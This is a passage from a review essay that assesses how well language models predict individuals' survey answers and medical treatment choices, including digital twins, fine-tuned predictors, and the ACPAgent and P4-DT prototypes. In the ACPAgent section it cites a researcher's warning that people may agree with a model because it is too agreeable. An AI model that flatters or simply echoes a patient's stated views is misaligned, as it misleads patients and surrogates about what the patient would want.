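All these kidney and flight results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Even Tsvilodub and colleagues, writing in October 2026, used the older Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Researchers have tested some newer models on related tasks. *DRACULA* (2026) gave models, including GPT-5, a user's past selections among the actions that an AI research assistant could take, and had them predict the user's next selections. The models did little better than a coin toss. Replacing the past selections with a figure for how often the user accepts an action made GPT-5's predictions worse, so the content of those selections helped somewhat.

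*Words or Deeds?* (2026) tests how well eight open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, predict people's decisions in repeated games with an AI agent. The models see a player's earlier decisions, the conversation or both. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the test doesn't show whether reasoning would help.

A current model that can run code might avoid the problem by writing a short program to fit the weights. Researchers could test this by giving such a model the 20 kidney decisions and comparing its accuracy with the neural network's 82%.

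For choices this simple, a developer could just use the fitted network, but it can only handle attributes that appear in its examples. A language model could also use a new attribute, such as whether a patient smokes, or an email in which the person explained their reasons. Calculating flight recommendations outside the language model improved them, which suggests combining the two, with a language model turning descriptions into attributes and a fitted model weighing them. This system would still need examples of the right kind of decision, and someone's choices between two strangers may be weak evidence of which treatment they would want for themselves.

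## Stronger models and training on human behaviour

The weak results so far might be temporary. Many of the models were already old when researchers tested them, and most had no special training in predicting people's choices. A more capable model might do better, as might one trained on records of human behaviour, and researchers have tried both approaches.

### Why skill with groups need not carry over

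Language models can already predict fairly well how groups will respond. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) cites a study in which simulated respondents predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. In the Columbia follow-up studies, GPT-4.1's average answers correlated at 0.77 with people's average answers across 133 questions. Yet Ahn and colleagues found that the same predictions explained only 4.4% of the variation in individuals' deviations from the average.

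This is partly because errors about individuals can cancel out in a group. If a model wrongly predicts that 50 people will refuse a treatment and that 50 others will accept it, its total for the group is right even though 100 of its predictions are wrong.

Even perfect knowledge of groups leaves a lot of uncertainty about their members. In the earlier example of age and resuscitation, a predictor that knew exactly how many people in each age group wanted resuscitation was still wrong about 320 people in 1,000. Learning more about each age group won't remove those errors, because the model needs facts that distinguish people within the same group.

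Polls, news reports and published experiments in the training text describe how populations answer questions, but hardly any of the text records how a particular private person filled in a questionnaire. A model that learns more from this text will probably improve mainly at predicting groups.

### Newer models, same people

Peng and colleagues used several models to build twins of their participants, giving each model a person's full survey record. Ahn and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in personal deviations each model explained, and the table shows their results.

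| Model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, least random setting | 4.44% |
| DeepSeek | 3.44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.14% |
| GPT-4.1, default setting | 3.05% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.81% |
| GPT-5 | 2.19% |

The comparison in the top row is slightly unfair to the other models. They ran at their default settings, where answers are partly random, which weakens the match with any particular person. At its default setting, GPT-4.1 ranks in the middle. Still, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro did better, though both are newer and more capable. Telling GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised its default result to 3.86% but slightly lowered its best one, to 4.27%.

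General ability matters up to a point. An open Llama model with 70 billion parameters explained 0.18% of the variation from a summary of each person's psychological scores, while GPT-4.1 explained at least 2.5% from the same summary.

The most likely reason for the plateau is that the Columbia survey records contain little information relevant to the new questions, so a stronger model can't learn much more from them. When the persona is more informative, a stronger model can make better use of it. The best evidence that better models will help comes from the interview agents built by Park's team, which closed about a third of the gap between the baseline and retest accuracy with GPT-4o and half of it with Claude Opus 5.5.

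### A test of models from late 2026

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested the models available in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees had answered 68 questions about their performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. Each model answered as 100 of these employees, based on 11 facts about each person, such as age, education, position and sector.

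Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the simulated sample resembles the real one, for instance in the distribution of answers and the correlations between questions. The score describes the group rather than individual people. The 11 newest models had a median of 0.64, compared with 0.70 for 36 older ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In eight of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than its predecessor, and in five of those the drop was larger than sampling noise. Claude Opus scored 0.79 in version 4.7, 0.74 in 4.8 and 0.61 in 5.5.

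These declines are weak evidence that the newer models are worse. Most of the drop for Claude Opus came from one component of the score, which is very unstable with only 100 people. The researchers also ran the models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so the newest ones did not perform as well as they could. When the researchers used only the 100 employees as the benchmark, eight language models scored higher than a typical second sample of 100 real people, so the score is a poor guide to which of the best models is better.

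The newer models' answers varied less from person to person than the older models' did. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that training assistants to give moderate answers may cause this, but they did not test the idea.

They also scored predictions for individuals, using 14 "decision models" that return a probability for every point on the answer scale instead of a written answer. One is a version of GPT-6 Luna. For each point except the highest, the scoring rule takes the predicted probability of an answer at or below that point, subtracts 1 if the person's real answer was at or below that point and 0 if it wasn't, and squares the result. The penalty is the average of these squares.

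Suppose someone answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A forecast that splits its probability equally between 3 and 4 gets a penalty of 0.0625, while one that puts all of it on 3 gets 0.25. The rule favours forecasts that show uncertainty, which a doctor would also want to see.

The researchers compared the models with a single forecast used for everyone, which was the frequency with which 163 other employees had chosen each answer. This is the average-answer baseline expressed as probabilities. All 14 decision models did worse, with penalties 6% to 55% higher (22% for GPT-6 Luna). Turning each forecast into a single answer left penalties 48% to 105% above the baseline.

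The 11 facts contained very little information about how people would answer. A regression fitted to the other employees' facts and answers reduced the penalty by only 1.0%. The decision models ranked people about as well as this regression, but their average forecasts were inaccurate and many exaggerated the differences between people. Mixing each forecast with the baseline, with a weight of only 5% to 25% on the model, gave results ranging from 0.5% worse than the baseline to 0.9% better.

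The researchers also tested older chatbots on about 30 individuals. They asked each chatbot the same questions 20 times per person and treated the spread of its answers as a forecast. These forecasts were at least 41% worse than the baseline, mostly because the chatbots gave the same answers too often. This part of the study left out the 11 newest chatbots. It also used a profile of only 11 facts about each person, so it doesn't show how chatbots might do with a long interview.

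### Asking for a forecast instead of role play

Most digital twins rely on role play, but a prompt can instead ask the model what the person would say. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. For each of 13 countries, it measured how far each prompt moved a model's answer towards the answers of people there, starting from the model's answer to the English question with no country mentioned.

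On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's starting answers differed from people's answers by 0.343 on average. Role play reduced this difference by 0.031, and asking for a forecast reduced it by 0.073. Forecasting also reduced the difference more than role play for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.075 against 0.059) and Qwen3-235B (0.034 against 0.020), though Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting questions. The two prompts worked equally well for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

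This finding concerns countries, and the measure used cannot detect skill at predicting individuals. It compares one answer from the model with the whole range of answers in a country. On questions with ordered options, a model scores best by giving the country's middle answer. A prompt that helps a model find that answer could leave it no better at identifying the people who disagree. To find out, researchers would have to use both kinds of prompt on twins of the same people and compare the correlations across people.

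### Information that the answers leave out

A model's internal activity may contain information about preferences that its answers don't reflect. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, looked for such information in seven small open models, using surveys from national elections in six countries. Their method has four steps:

1. They train a simple classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which party a political statement belongs to. The statements come from voting-advice websites.
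2. They search the model for components that point in the same direction as the classifier, or in the opposite one, and keep those that affect the probability of the party's name.
3. They give the model descriptions of imaginary voters, who differ in such things as age, education, income and views on immigration, and measure how strongly each description activates each party's components.
4. They average these measurements over many descriptions to estimate how a group votes.

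The estimates often matched the election surveys better than the probabilities the models assigned to the parties when asked directly. In many countries the method helped most with demographic facts such as age and education, and its success varied between parties and models.

These results are also about groups. The closest evidence on individuals comes from the flight experiment, in which Tsvilodub and colleagues improved the recommendations by reading preferences from a model's internal activity. Those travellers were simulated, so it is unclear whether this method would work for a real patient.

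### Training on psychology and social science experiments

The other remedy is to train a model on what people chose. In 2025, Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on individual choices from many psychology experiments. Centaur can predict the choices of participants who were not in its training data.

However, Centaur is given a participant's earlier trials in the same experiment. If someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, their first 30 choices show whether they tend to stay with a machine that has just paid out or try the other one, which is strong evidence about round 31. Predicting the next choice in a series is much like predicting the rest of someone's kidney decisions from the first 20. It is very different from predicting what a person will do in a task they have never tried.

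The Columbia follow-up studies set this harder problem. Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the base for some of their twins and gave it the summary of each person's psychological scores. It explained 0.20% of the variation in personal deviations, compared with 0.18% for an ordinary Llama model. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama base, the prompt format or the unfamiliar questions may have caused the weak result. Centaur's training seems to have added almost nothing here, though this doesn't show that Centaur predicts poorly in the kind of experiment it was trained on.

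Socrates, the model that Ahn and colleagues tested on the SocSci210 experiments, had similar training. Kolluri and colleagues made two versions of it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 170 of those experiments. One version used supervised fine-tuning, which makes the answer a participant gave more probable. The other used preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the variation in personal deviations each version explained.

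| Model | 170 training studies | 40 new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, supervised fine-tuning | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, preference optimisation | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not trained on these studies | 1.50% | 1.77% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best result on the training studies and the worst on the new ones. The same was true of average answers, whose correlation with people's averages was 0.91 in the training studies but only 0.50 in the new ones. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned what people say about the subjects of those 170 studies, and which kinds of people say it, but this knowledge was of little use for other subjects.

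Socrates was trained on 170 studies of human behaviour. On new studies, its better version did about as well as GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training. The training may still have helped, since Socrates is built on a different model that may have been weaker to begin with. But it did not produce a general ability to predict individuals.

### Twins that vary as much as people do

The Columbia researchers also fine-tuned models on their own participants' answers. For the follow-up studies, they trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce their participants' answers to the original survey, then used it to predict the same people's answers to the new questions. For the original dataset, they trained the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on data from 500 people. The table compares the twins before and after this training. The last row shows what share of the variation in personal deviations was explained by the twins' predictions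 of people's responses to particular questions.

| | Follow-up studies, before | Follow-up studies, after | Original dataset, before | Original dataset, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 63% | 93% | 58% | 72% |
| Correlation between the twins' and people's average answers | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Question-specific variation explained | 4.3% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 0.5% |

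In the follow-up studies, fine-tuning made the twins differ from one another almost as much as people do, which would have corrected one of the five distortions that Peng and colleagues describe. But the twins became worse at predicting individuals' answers, and their average answers moved further from people's.

A wider spread can make predictions worse even if the averages are right:

average squared error ÷ variance of people's answers = 1 + s² − 2rs

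Here r is the correlation across people, and s is the spread of the twins' answers divided by the spread of people's answers. Predicting the average for everyone makes s zero, so the error is 1. If r is 0.2, the best choice of s is also 0.2, which lowers the error to 0.96. The ordinary GPT-4.1 twins have an r of about 0.2 and an s of about 0.6, which gives an error of 1.12. The fine-tuned twins have an r of about 0.15 and an s of about 0.9, which gives 1.54, so most of their added variety is error.

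The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had some technical problems. Peng and colleagues report that it followed instructions less well, and that at its least random setting its average answers were about 20 points out of 100 away from people's, compared with 9 before fine-tuning. Two other fine-tuned versions, run with more randomness, had averages only 9 or 10 points off. They also explained less about individuals than the original model did at its default setting, so the poor averages can't fully account for the weaker results on individuals.

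In the follow-up studies, the fine-tuned twins improved in one respect, capturing people's general tendency to give high or low answers slightly better. They explained 2.2% of the variation instead of 1.6%. That would help identify someone who agrees with everything, but a doctor needs to know how a patient's view of a feeding tube differs from their view of pain relief.

### A small set of weights for each person

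The fine-tuned twins shared a single set of weights, so the persona in the prompt still had to supply everything about the individual. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead stores some of that information in separate weights for each person, using only about 20 to 40 of that person's survey answers.

They first train one adapter, a small set of extra weights, on everybody's answers. A mathematical decomposition then splits the adapter into 64 directions, each with a strength. These directions are the main ways in which training on the survey changed the model. For each person, the method keeps the directions fixed and learns how to strengthen, weaken or combine them:

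one person's weights = original weights + shared directions × (shared strengths + personal adjustments) + a small personal remainder

Because the directions are shared, 4,096 adjustments can replace about 524,000 separate weights for each of the model's large weight tables. This reduces storage and leaves less capacity to memorise a few dozen answers. A compressed version, Aplaud+, needs less than 2% of the storage of an earlier method that gives each person a full adapter, and training for each person takes a minute or two.

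The table gives the percentage of answers that each method predicted correctly in four opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center and in the General Social Survey. Aplaud+ here uses Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first column shows the best of five adapters that used the same base model and were shared by all respondents.

| Survey | Best shared adapter | Aplaud+ | GPT-5 with profile | GPT-5 with five relevant past answers |
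|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 65.9 | 68.8 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| Trust in science | 74.5 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| Family and relationships | 60.1 | 65.4 | 49.5 | 61.7 |
| Economic inequality | 47.1 | 49.9 | 45.7 | 52.1 |
| General Social Survey | 56.5 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 51.1 |

On the Pew surveys, the personal weights improved on the best shared adapter by about three to five percentage points, a respectable gain from a few dozen answers. Li and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from using a person's whole record, whereas a prompt with five past answers may leave out something important.

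The last two rows are less favourable. GPT-5 did better than Aplaud+ on both without any training, by reading five of the person's most relevant answers. On the General Social Survey, one of the shared adapters beat every personalised method by at least five points. The adapter had no such lead when Li and colleagues repeated the test with a different base model, so the result may be a fluke. Still, it suggests that learning what people generally say can help prediction more than learning about the individual. The main comparison doesn't include a majority-answer baseline, so it is hard to tell how much any of these methods gain from information about the individual.

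Adding five past answers to the profile raised GPT-5's accuracy by about eight points on average, more than changing models did in any of the studies above.

### Missing answers and new questions

Training on human answers helps much more when other people have already answered the question. Kim and Lee fine-tuned a language model on many years of General Social Survey data. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, the model predicted individuals' missing answers well but was less successful with questions that had never been in the survey.

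When one person's answer is missing, the model can learn from everyone else's answers to the same question. It can learn how common each answer is and, for example, that people who oppose gun permits tend to give a particular one. For a new question, the model has to infer both from what the words mean. Socrates also had to do this for studies it was not trained on. The regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted to the Columbia data did not, because it learned from other participants' answers to each question.

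This is partly good news for predicting patients' wishes. Researchers can ask thousands of people about resuscitation, feeding tubes and ventilators, so a model can learn from other people's answers to the same question it has to predict for a patient. The model would still need relevant information about the patient, and it would face the harder problem of predicting the answer to a new question whenever the survey hadn't covered the patient's situation.

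## Language models tested on treatment choices

Few researchers have asked a language model to predict which treatment a particular patient would choose. The larger tests used artificial patients, and the tests with real people involved only a dozen or so.

### Choosing between two cancer treatments

A discrete choice experiment measures what people care about by having them repeatedly choose between two options. The options differ in several features, called attributes, such as how long a treatment prolongs life and what it costs. Usually neither option is better on every attribute, so each choice gives some evidence of which trade-offs the person would accept. Researchers can fit a statistical model to many such choices to estimate how much weight people give to each attribute, as a logistic regression could for Eva's choices between kidney patients.

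Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues at Duke University used this method to test GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026). They used the real choices of people with a history of cancer to simulate 50 patients with similar choices. Each simulated patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient. GPT-4 read 28 of a patient's choices and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5% of the time when the 28 questions were the same for every patient, and 69.9% when they were chosen at random.

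With five examples, GPT-4 was right only 53% of the time, close to chance. With ten it reached 64%, and further examples helped less. It also did better on questions where the two treatments differed more obviously.

GPT-4 may have learned from the examples what patients in general want. In later work, the same team describes the earlier accuracy of about 70% as a result for average choices, from data in which people's preferences were much alike. If patients weigh survival and cost similarly, one patient's choices are good evidence about all of them. Whether GPT-4 did well also depends on how often the most common answer to each question would have been right, and on how well a conventional model would have done with the same 28 choices. On a different task, the small networks that Dickerson and colleagues fitted to 20 of a person's choices reached 82% accuracy.

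The team's earlier conference abstract, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), reports that accuracy varied between patients, with a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points for the fixed questions and 10.9 for the random ones. With 20 predictions per patient, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points even if GPT-4 had a 70% chance of getting each prediction right, so this variation doesn't show that some patients were harder to predict.

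The abstract also compares GPT-4 with caregivers, whose accuracy it gives as 50%, well below the 68% in the review of surrogate studies. Neither figure is a fair comparison, because the patients were synthetic and had no relatives who could answer the same questions.

### Kidney patients with different priorities

For *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team generated 605 patients who differed more from one another. Each patient made six choices between two kidneys offered for transplant. The kidneys differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 read some of a patient's choices and predicted one that the researchers had held back.

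| Earlier choices shown | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 72.0–78.8% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 74.7–81.3% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 76.7–83.0% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can predict individual preferences. The improvement from one choice to five is some evidence for that, but it amounts to about 27 more correct predictions among 605 patients. Five choices also give GPT-4 more information than one does about what kidney patients in general want. GPT-4 achieved most of its accuracy with a single choice, which can reveal very little about how someone weighs three attributes. Giving GPT-4 a different patient's five choices would show how much of the 80% accuracy depends on information about the individual.

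GPT-4 also gave a confidence score for its predictions, which averaged 75.6 out of 100 when it was given one earlier choice and about 79 when it was given three or five. These averages are close to its actual accuracy, but they don't show whether a doctor could use the scores to identify doubtful predictions. A program that gave every patient a score of 79 would match the accuracy just as well.

### What a synthetic patient can and cannot show

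To create the kidney patients, the researchers used a mixed logit model that had been part of the original study of real patients. A mixed logit model assumes that everyone considers the same attributes but that the weights vary from person to person. The computer draws a set of weights for each synthetic patient, uses them to give each kidney a score, and then makes a partly random choice:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

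Suppose that, for one patient, each extra year of normal function adds 0.5 to a kidney's score and each extra year of waiting subtracts 1. Kidney A would work four years longer than kidney B but requires waiting one year longer, so its score is higher by 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1. The formula then gives a probability of 0.73 that the patient chooses A. Even a predictor with this patient's exact weights would be wrong about such a pair 27% of the time.

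Synthetic patients are useful because the researchers know the weights. They can calculate the best possible score, as Qiu and colleagues did for their simulated travellers, and find out whether 80% is close to it. They can also generate as many patients as they like, including ones with rare priorities, and check whether GPT-4 recognises them.

However, the formula makes every choice follow from a few weights plus random noise. A real patient may refuse any treatment that means another operation, whatever its other attributes, or may change priorities on learning that a daughter is pregnant. Synthetic patients can't do either unless someone programs them to. They also have no letters, medical history or religion, so the kidney study cannot test whether a P4 could infer treatment wishes from these. It tests whether GPT-4 can continue a pattern that a statistical model produced. Predicting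 from past choices requires that skill, but predicting a real person is harder.

### The prototype behind the 86.7% figure

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a Singaporean study, tested ACPAgent with 15 people aged 41 to 68. ACPAgent is a prototype that uses GPT-4o to speak for someone about resuscitation (CPR). Participants first told it which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. In each of five scenarios, they then chose for or against CPR, read the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. The agent's next prompt included the participant's latest choice, preferences and comments.

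Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a project at the National University of Singapore to build a working P4, cites this figure as the result of an early prototype. But participants read the agent's argument before saying whether they agreed, and in nine of the 65 cases the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen. The agent matched the choices people made beforehand in 56 cases, or 74.7%.

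The published decisions also allow a comparison with the average-answer baseline.

| Scenario | Participants who wanted CPR | Most common answer correct | ACPAgent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable illness | 12 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, one to two years to live | 8 of 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Long dependency and a nursing home | 6 of 15 | 9 | 12 |
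| Weeks to live, relatives disagree | 3 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 32 of 75 | 53 | 56 |

The agent got three more of the 75 decisions right than guessing the most common answer did. The difference grows to about seven if each person's own answer is left out when finding the most common one, which matters in a group this small.

Even that lead doesn't show that the agent could apply people's values to new situations. From the second scenario on, it recommended the participant's previous choice in 57 of 60 cases. It was right 44 times, while always repeating the previous choice would have been right 43 times. Participants changed their answer from one scenario to the next 17 times, and the agent predicted only two of those changes. This is why it did so badly in the third scenario, where several people who had wanted CPR as cancer patients with a year or two to live no longer wanted it once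 they were bedbound.

A predictor is most needed when the situation has changed since the patient last expressed a wish, and the prototype mostly failed in those cases. One participant said the agent "just followed what I want".

Sim and colleagues designed the prototype to study how people would want to use such an agent, not to measure its accuracy. Kenny Choo, who led the team, warns in *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* (Asia Research News) against treating the 86.7% as a measure of success, since people can also agree because they defer to a machine or because the model is too agreeable. Choo adds that people who adopt the agent's wording may also adopt a position they did not hold.

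The discussions afterwards also show how hard it can be to infer a choice from a person's values. One widow knew that CPR seldom works and cared little whether it saved her, but she chose it in four of the five scenarios so that her children would feel that everyone had tried. A model given only her doubts about CPR would probably have predicted that she would refuse it. Another participant said she would accept CPR if she could assume a return to normal life, but would refuse it if it meant staying on a tube in intensive care until she died. Her answer can be right or wrong only if the scenario specifies which outcome is likely.

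### P4-DT

In the most direct test of a personalised predictor so far, published in August 2026, P4-DT's developers tested it with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. The system questions patients about medical dilemmas and then predicts their choices in later ones. It predicted correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for surrogates alone and 61.7% for surrogates who had its help. It was 15 percentage points more accurate than predictions based only on patients' ratings of their values.

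These percentages are consistent with 60 decisions, five for each of the 12 patients. Sixty is the smallest number of decisions that could be divided equally among the patients and give 55.0%. The 95% intervals in the table treat the 60 decisions as independent.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Correct out of 60 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4-DT | 81.7% | 49 | 70–89% |
| Value ratings alone | 66.7% | 40 | 54–77% |
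| Surrogates with P4-DT's help | 61.7% | 37 | 49–73% |
| Surrogates alone | 55.0% | 33 | 42–67% |

The true uncertainty is larger because some patients are probably easier to predict than others, so five decisions from one patient provide less information than one decision from each of five patients. If results from the same patient had a correlation of 0.2, the range for P4-DT would widen to about 66–91%.

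P4-DT's 15-point lead over the surrogates is probably not due to chance. The evidence for it is weakest if P4-DT and the surrogates never made the same mistake. In that case, P4-DT was right on 27 decisions that the surrogates got wrong, and wrong on 11 that they got right. If the decisions were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The same calculation for the value ratings gives a split of 20 to 11, which would occur about 15% of the time.

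The 81.7% is more impressive the more evenly the patients' answers were divided. If four fifths of them gave the same answer to each question, always predicting the most common answer would be right on 48 decisions, one fewer than P4-DT. If they divided as in the prototype's scenarios, that method would be right on 42 or 43. If they split evenly, it would be right on 30, and P4-DT's result would be strong evidence that its predictions reflected differences between individuals. The surrogates' low score suggests that the decisions were harder or more evenly divided than in most studies of relatives, but it isn't conclusive, because relatives sometimes do much worse than always predicting the most common answer would.

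The result also depends on how similar the test dilemmas were to those in the questioning. Suppose a patient says during the questioning that she would refuse a ventilator if she were going to remain fully dependent on others. If the test dilemma involves a feeding tube in the same condition, predicting her refusal is useful but requires very little inference. If it involves a risky operation that might restore her independence, the system has to infer how much risk she would take. The gain over value ratings fits the pattern in the survey studies, where answers to similar questions helped far more than general descriptions of a person. Researchers could test how far the predictions generalise by grouping the test cases by their similarity to the dilemmas in the questioning and reporting accuracy for each group.

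With assistance, the surrogates got only four more of the 60 decisions right. They would have got 16 more right if they had adopted all of P4-DT's predictions. They may have trusted their own knowledge of the patient, kept to what they would want themselves, or followed the system on some decisions where it was wrong and they had been right. If surrogates still make the decisions, their assisted accuracy of 61.7% is a better guide to what patients would gain than P4-DT's 81.7%.

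Choo points out that when a patient has nobody to speak for them, the alternative to a machine is often a stranger. The system's accuracy on its own matters more in these cases, and it has to be more accurate than simply assuming that each patient wants what most patients want.

### When the patient's values are in the prompt

Other studies gave a model the patient's values and asked it what doctors should do. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (Nolan, Balch and colleagues, 2024) used simulated patients with documented values. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting those values. Because the patients were invented, the experts could judge only whether a recommendation fit the documented values, not whether the patient would have chosen it.

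A more recent experiment measured how far stated values change a recommendation. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models two cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology, and added a sentence about what the patient wanted. In one version, for example, the patient said that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Each model then rated how aggressive its recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5. The measure of sensitivity was:

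value sensitivity = size of the change in the rating ÷ 4

The score is the change in points divided by 4, the largest possible change. The models' averages ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points. The paper also gives these averages as 3% to 7% of the largest possible change, but it seems to have divided by 4 twice. The correct figures are 13% to 27%. When a preference clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1 always moved in the right direction, while Gemini 3 Pro did so 62.5% of the time.

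All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, so an explanation that mentions those values is poor evidence that they affected the recommendation. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't increase its sensitivity to them. Requiring it to score each treatment option against several criteria raised its average sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.23, but the increase could be due to chance.

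When the patient stated no preference, the models' ratings also differed, averaging 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. This 1.5-point difference is larger than the average effect of a patient's stated values on any of the models, so the choice of model could matter more than what the patient said.

A small change can be appropriate, because some of the preferences, such as wanting a say in decisions, have little to do with how aggressive treatment should be, and medical facts may leave few reasonable options. The experiment used only two cases, and no clinician checked the models' ratings. It also asked for recommendations, whereas a P4 has to predict what the patient would choose. Still, a predictor that responds too weakly to clear statements would tend to give patients with unusual wishes the model's default answer.

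### A trial that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether a language model can predict hypothetical treatment choices by recruiting patients and the relatives who would decide for them. The patients would answer practice dilemmas and share any other records they wished to. They would then make a new set of choices before seeing any predictions, and the researchers would store every prediction before looking at those choices.

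The new choices should cover several treatments and include questions that divide patients fairly evenly. Each choice should state the likely outcomes, and some should differ greatly from the practice dilemmas. Patients should also be able to say that they are unsure or would accept a treatment for a limited time, since several of the Singaporean participants found a plain yes or no inadequate.

All the predictors would have to face the same decisions. Each comparison in the table answers a different question.

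| The language model's competitor | What a win for the language model would show |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among other patients | It knows more than what patients usually want |
| The same model with another patient's records | Its advantage comes from information about this patient |
| A statistical model of the patient's practice choices and other people's answers | It adds something to conventional methods |
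| The surrogate alone | It predicts better than the person who would now decide |

The same trial could test Marchegiani's dilemma by giving all the surrogates the patient's relevant statements but giving only some of them the model's prediction as well.

A trial with about 150 patients would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting that the language model is more accurate than the most common answer, if its true advantage is five percentage points. This assumes that each patient makes ten choices, that either the model or the most common answer, but not both, is correct on a quarter of them, and that results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.1. The researchers would need more patients to learn how well the model does for those who want something unusual, and they should report that result separately.

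The patients should answer again after a few weeks to establish the retest ceiling. They should also answer after a year or more, because the review cited by Prince and colleagues found that many people's wishes change.

Predictions about real decisions are much harder to check. *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, a news article, describes plans by a researcher named Ahmad to test models on patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. Ahmad can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms the choice. Even then, the patient may have come to accept whatever was done for them.
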